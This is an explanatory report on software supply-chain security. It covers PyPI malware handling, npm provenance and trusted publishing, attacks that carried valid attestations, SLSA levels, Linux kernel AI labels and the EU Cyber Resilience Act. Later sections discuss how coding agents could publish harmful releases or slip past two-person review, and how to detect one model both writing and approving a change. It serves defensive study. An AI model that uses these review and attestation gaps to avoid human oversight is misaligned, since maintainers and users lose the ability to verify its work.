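PyPI relies heavily on outside researchers who scan new packages and report what they find. In 2025 it handled more than 2,000 malware reports, 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day (PyPI, 2025). The workload is growing. In *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, Larson (2026) counts more than 2,800 reports in about a year and more than 900 new projects a day.

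Four hours is a good response time for a new package that hardly anyone uses, but it is slow for a popular one. The malicious LiteLLM versions received about 780 downloads a minute, so a four-hour exposure would have meant nearly 190,000 downloads. Scanning before release would help most with popular packages, because each minute of exposure leads to more downloads.

Some malware escapes scanners for much longer. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that began on September 25 and was still running when the security company Island reported it in early December. The eight packages looked harmless to scanners that tested them one at a time, and the attacker kept revising them to avoid detection. A three-day cooldown would have done little against a package that stayed undetected for weeks. A reviewer who read the code of only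 one package might have missed the threat too.

AI-written code may also be making malware scanners less accurate. In *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly*, the developer of the malware scanner hexora reports that the number of packages published each week has risen by 30 percent since 2025, and attributes the rise to AI. Many of the new packages set off false alarms because their AI-written code needlessly uses risky programming methods that malware also uses. The post gives no false-alarm rate, but if harmless packages increasingly look like malware, the people who run scanners will have to check more false alarms or relax the rules that catch real attacks.

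## What signed build records and authorship labels can prove

The hijacked releases of Nx and Cline lacked a provenance attestation, the signed record of a build. But later in 2026, attackers published harmful packages with valid attestations.

### One release, from source code to installation

Suppose the maintainers of the pottery studio's calendar package keep their code in a public GitHub repository and want to publish a new version on npm. They once needed a token, a long-lived publishing password that an attacker could steal and reuse. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced an alternative in which the maintainers tell npm which repository and workflow (a script that GitHub runs automatically) may publish the package. Nobody then has to store a token.

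A release then goes through roughly these steps, according to *Details on npm provenance*:

1. A maintainer starts the workflow, and GitHub runs it on a temporary machine in its cloud. The machine fetches one commit, a saved state of the source code, and packs it into the file that users will download.
2. GitHub gives the workflow a signed identity token that names its repository.
3. npm's command-line program writes a provenance statement, which links the package's name, version and checksum to the source commit and the workflow.
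4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore returns a certificate that lasts ten minutes and repeats GitHub's details of the build. The program signs the statement and deletes the keys.
5. Sigstore enters the signed statement in a public log, where later tampering would be visible.
6. npm compares the statement with the certificate and the checksum with the uploaded file. It then signs a second statement that it accepted this version from an authorised publisher.
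7. The studio's developer installs the package and runs npm's audit command, which verifies the signatures and checks that they belong to the copy that arrived.

npm makes the comparison in step 6 because a tampered build could write false details into the statement but not into the certificate.

| Part of the record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source commit | Which saved state of the code the build started from | Whether anybody reviewed that code |
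| Build details | Which workflow ran, and that it ran in the cloud and not on somebody's laptop | Whether the workflow itself does something harmful |
| Signature | Nobody has changed the statement since the build | Whether the person who started the build should have been able to |
| Public log | The statement existed at the recorded time | Whether anyone has ever looked at it |
| npm's own statement | npm accepted the release as authorised | Whether npm authorised the right party |
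| The installer's check | The installed file is the one that the workflow produced | Whether the package's own dependencies are safe |

All of this depends on GitHub, Sigstore and npm acting honestly. GitHub owns npm, so for many packages one company stores the code, runs the build and distributes the result. The public log, which GitHub doesn't run, makes it harder for the registry to change its account of a package later.

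A signed build record would have helped against the xz backdoor, part of which was in the release files but not in the repository. If users had accepted only releases that a build service made from the public code, the attacker would have had to put the whole backdoor in the repository, where readers could find it.

npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users to install their dependencies before running the audit command, so the command checks packages only after they have been downloaded. This limitation matters less now that npm blocks installation scripts by default.

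Many packages also have no record to check. npm can't issue provenance for builds from private repositories or builds on developers' own machines. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023) advised registries not to require provenance for every package, because newcomers should be able to publish quickly. But it recommended that a registry refuse a release without provenance if earlier versions had it, unless the maintainers had announced the change in advance. This rule seems sensible, and it would have blocked the unauthorised version of Cline.

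npm continues to accept publishing tokens after a project adopts trusted publishing, unless the maintainers turn them off. A project could therefore switch to trusted publishing, forget an old token and remain exposed to the kind of token theft that trusted publishing is meant to prevent.

### Valid records on harmful releases

According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". It gives developers a link to the source code and build instructions, which they can inspect. Few developers will do this for hundreds of packages, and a green check mark on npm's website may discourage them from trying.

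On June 1, 2026, attackers published a credential-stealing worm in more than 30 packages from Red Hat's cloud services. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages carried valid provenance and that npm's trusted publishing accepted them. The attackers controlled a maintainer's account, and the releases came from temporary branches outside the protected main branch.

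The attestations were accurate, and they recorded a branch that no legitimate release should have come from. A rule that accepted releases only from the main branch could have rejected all of these releases. As npm described its settings in September 2025, maintainers could specify the repository, the workflow file and a GitHub "environment", but not the branch in a separate field. npm recommends using an environment to require a person's approval before a release.

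Trusted publishing removes the npm publishing token that an attacker could steal, but anyone who gains enough control of the GitHub repository can still publish. So can a coding agent with permission to edit the release workflow. If the agent added a harmful step by mistake, the attestation would accurately record the faulty workflow.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another case, from September: the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance. That month, GitHub announced in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that maintainers who hold releases for a person's approval can now approve them only after a malware scan has finished. Unlike an attestation, a scan examines the code.

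### The flaw reported in October 2026

Researchers at Bloom Security found that a stranger could sometimes publish new versions of another person's npm package without stealing any credentials. They counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

npm had recognised an authorised repository by its name. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number, but npm ignored it until the package had been published successfully from that repository once. Names on GitHub can pass to new owners, so an old authorisation could end up applying to a stranger. In The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), Golan Myers of Bloom compares this to a lock that "checks the address on the door rather than who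 owns the house".

A release made this way would have carried a valid attestation in which every statement was true, including that the named repository had built the package. A careful user who looked up the repository's name would probably have been reassured, because it was the name the maintainers had given npm.

Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on July 8 and didn't answer six later messages. On October 2, GitHub announced a fix. A new authorisation now expires unless the maintainers publish successfully within 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz points out that GitHub's statement doesn't specify whether this also applies to authorisations maintainers had used before the change. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

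The exposed packages averaged only several hundred downloads a month, so most were minor. Bloom argues that coding agents make obscure packages more dangerous, and estimates that agents on a developer's machine install close to 350 packages a month, not counting dependencies. Bloom is a security company, so it has some interest in the risk looking large. Its estimate may still be consistent with Twist and Zhang's finding that agents rarely add new dependencies, since agents may be installing many packages that a project already uses.

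npm's check was mechanical, and no model's opinion played a part in it. It gave consistent answers, but for more than a year it compared the wrong piece of information.

### SLSA's build and source levels

SLSA grades the controls behind such records. Its build levels cover how a package was made from source code, and its source levels cover how that code was produced. Version 1.2 added the source levels (SLSA, 2025), and separate levels for dependencies and for the build environment are still in development.

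| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build system made the package | The code is under version control |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | A complete history, with tamper-resistant evidence of who changed what |
| 3 | A build service with stronger protection against tampering | The platform enforces the organisation's own rules |
| 4 | No such level | Two trusted persons agree to every change |

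npm's attestations fit the description of build level 2. A high build level implies nothing about the source level, so a package can come from an excellent build service and from code that one agent wrote and merged alone. Someone who wants to know whether anyone reviewed the code has to check the source level, if the project publishes one.

The platform that stores the code reports the code's SLSA source level in a short summary attestation. SLSA's requirements list values for that summary only up to level 3, apparently by oversight, so there is no standard value for reporting that two people reviewed the code.

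Because trusted persons are human by definition, an AI approval can't satisfy the two-person rule. The rule accepts either an author and a reviewer who are different trusted persons, or two trusted reviewers. Applied to coding agents, that gives these results:

| Who proposes the change | Who approves it | Meets the two-person rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, whose agent wrote the code under the developer's account | Another developer | Yes |
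| A developer | Copilot | No |
| A coding agent with its own account | One developer | No |
| A coding agent with its own account | Two developers | Yes |

The exemption for trusted robots could offer a way around the rule. SLSA's definition requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. A coding agent might literally meet this requirement, since a studio's developer can't alter Anthropic's or OpenAI's model. But that developer can get the agent to write almost anything by asking, which would defeat the purpose of level 4. SLSA's examples, Dependabot and programs that move code between repositories, have much narrower jobs. An organisation that exempted a general coding agent would be stretching the definition, and its users might not know unless it published its rules.

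Even without the exemption, a level 4 record doesn't prove that a person read the code. Two people must agree to the final version of each change, and the review *should* cover security. But the second developer could ask an AI reviewer for a verdict and approve the change without reading it. The record would correctly list two trusted persons even if models had written and checked all the code.

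### The Linux kernel's label and the human sign-off

SLSA's records identify accounts, and a developer's account doesn't reveal whether the developer or a model wrote the code. Some projects therefore ask contributors to disclose AI use. The best-known rule is that of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its developers agreed in 2025 that a human must answer for every contribution. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the written policy came out with Linux 7.0. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the policy, made no commitment to enforce it.

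Every contribution to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The human who submits the code is also responsible for reviewing everything the AI wrote.

The sign-off is an ordinary line of text, not a cryptographic signature. It records who takes responsibility, which is useful when something goes wrong, but it can't show that the person did the required review.

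A second line, "Assisted-by", discloses the use of AI. The original format included the agent's name and the model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing both with the word "LLM", arguing that model names were free advertising for software companies and added "little or no useful information". Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, signed off on the change.

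Brauner's argument makes sense if the purpose is accountability, since the human submitter is responsible whichever model they used. But the model's name would help researchers study shared failures. If they found that one version of a model often omitted a certain check, maintainers could search for the code it had helped write. With the shorter label, maintainers could only search for code that involved some language model. They also couldn't tell whether the model that reviewed a patch had also written it.

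Both labels depend on the contributor's cooperation. A developer can delete the line, type a false one, or copy code out of a chat window without adding one. Some projects restrict AI-written code, which gives contributors a reason to hide it. The line can also disappear by accident when somebody merges or edits a change, as agents' text signatures on GitHub sometimes do.

Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, also proposed a notice telling any AI assistant to read the rules before contributing. The notice may reduce accidental omissions, but agents don't always follow written rules, as Matter found with missing packages.

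When a developer signs a commit, the signature proves that the holder of a certain key vouched for its contents, including the authorship label, but not that the label is correct.

### Records that name the reviewer or the model

A platform that runs the AI itself can keep a more reliable record than a contributor can. Since November 2026, GitHub has provided fields that let other programs identify Copilot's reviews and comments. The fields can also show the level of thoroughness the customer chose for a review, when GitHub has that information, and which custom instructions and outside tools Copilot reported using for a comment.

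GitHub's announcement mentions no field for the model. Knowing which models GitHub usually chooses wouldn't be enough to identify the one behind a given review, because the same update lets Copilot switch to another model when its preferred one is unavailable. Two reviews of the same pull request, with the same settings, could come from different models without the customer knowing.

Agent Trace, an open format that the makers of Cursor published in early 2026, can label a range of lines as human, AI or mixed, and has a field for the model's identifier. A project could use it, for example, to distinguish twenty lines an agent wrote from five a developer added by hand. But the coding tool supplies this information, so a reader has to trust the tool and anyone who has handled the record since.

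TODO Group (2026), whose members run companies' open-source programmes, describes an approach that adds signatures. It uses SLSA and Sigstore, among other systems, to record how software was made. A project can require approval from a set number of people so that nobody merges their own work, and the approvals become part of the record. The agent's operating instructions are in a file with its own history, so a reviewer can see what the agent was supposed to do. The records stay with the code if the project moves to another platform.

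A signed build record is more reliable evidence than an authorship label that anyone can delete. It still can't show whether the person who approved a change understood it, or whether a developer brought in code from an AI tool outside the system.

### What a bill of materials lists

In 2021 the US Department of Commerce published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials. They include each component's supplier, name and version, how the components depend on one another, and who compiled the list and when. Most organisations use one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, so that programs can read the list.

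The studio's list should include the calendar package, the time-zone package it depends on, and the date-reading package that the time-zone package depends on. If somebody hijacked one of them, the developer could check within seconds whether the studio used the affected version. A list would similarly have helped companies find out which of their products contained the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

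A malicious package appears in a list like any other, so the list can't help until someone discovers the problem. It normally doesn't record who wrote or reviewed the studio's own code, so the faulty booking lookup wouldn't appear in it. Some newer lists include AI models, but usually because the product runs them. A chatbot's list might name the language model the chatbot runs on but not the one that wrote its code.

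A bill of materials can also omit copied code. OpenAI's team had Codex rewrite part of a public package instead of installing it, and a bill of materials would probably not list the original. If researchers later found a flaw in the original design, an automatic search of the list would not show that the rewritten code might share it. As rewriting takes less work, more software could contain adapted code that no list connects to its source.

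### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require bills of materials for many products. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, with some exceptions, and its requirements take effect in stages. The dates below come from the law as adopted in 2024.

| From | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using, and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours |
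| December 11, 2027 | Meet the remaining requirements, including secure design, handling of vulnerabilities, security updates and a bill of materials |

The bill of materials must be machine-readable and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. For the studio's application, a list that met this minimum could include the calendar package but omit the two packages beneath it. Attackers can target dependencies at any level, so a manufacturer has good reason to list more than the law requires. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the list, but authorities can ask to see it.

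Manufacturers must also take care when they include other people's components, and may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. These rules could matter a great deal for coding agents, because Singla and colleagues found that agents sometimes introduce component versions with known flaws when a safe one is available. Not every known flaw is exploitable in a given product, but a manufacturer that never checks its agents' choices will find it hard to show that it took care.

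The law places these duties on the manufacturer, whether a person or a model wrote the code. It doesn't require a label for AI-written code or a record of which model reviewed it. A company could comply even if one model wrote and approved every change, provided the product met the security requirements.

The Act probably doesn't apply to the studio's website, because the studio offers it as a service and doesn't sell a product, but it could apply to a phone app that the studio sold. Volunteers who give away a package like the calendar one without any commercial activity are also largely exempt, though a company that puts their package into a product is responsible for it.

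### What would reveal that one model wrote and approved a change

None of these records was designed to detect a closed loop, but several contain part of the necessary information.

| Fact to record | Where part of it exists now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the code that the reviewer approved | The platform's history of commits and approvals | Little, provided a new commit cancels earlier approvals |
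| The model and version that wrote each part | Agent Trace, some projects' labels, and session logs such as those in *AgentLogs* | Confirmation from whoever ran the model |
| Every model that took part in the review | GitHub's fields identify Copilot | The models' names and versions, including the one that combined the findings |
| What the reviewer could see | GitHub's list of the sources Copilot reported | Whether the reviewer shared the writer's session or read its explanation |
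| Whose approval allowed the merge | The platform's approvals and rules | A lasting copy of the rules in force at that moment |
| Whether a person examined the code | An approval from a person's account | Evidence that the person read it |

The company that ran the model should sign the statement of which model it was, because a developer can alter a label and may not know the model. GitHub is well placed to do this for Copilot because it runs the cloud coding agent, the reviewer and the merge rules. If Claude Code wrote a change and Copilot approved it, Anthropic and GitHub would each have to sign part of the record. Brauner's complaint about advertising would be weaker here, because the names could stay in a separate record instead of in every public commit.

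Model names alone might mislead, because two products can give the same model different names, and one model can be a lightly retrained version of another. A useful record would need to identify each model the same way across products and show which models share an origin. Companies may be reluctant to reveal that much about how they build their products.

The studio could publish the result through SLSA, which lets an organisation add its own properties to the summary attestation for a version of its source code. For example, the studio could define a property to mean that different models wrote and reviewed every change. SLSA leaves the meaning of such properties to the organisation, so users would still need to know how the studio established that the models were different.

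Such a record would be much better at revealing a closed loop than at ruling one out. If signed vendor statements listed the same model as writer and approver, that would be strong evidence that it had done both. If they listed different models, the developer might still have pasted in code from a private session with the reviewing model, which would not be recorded in any vendor's statement about the change.
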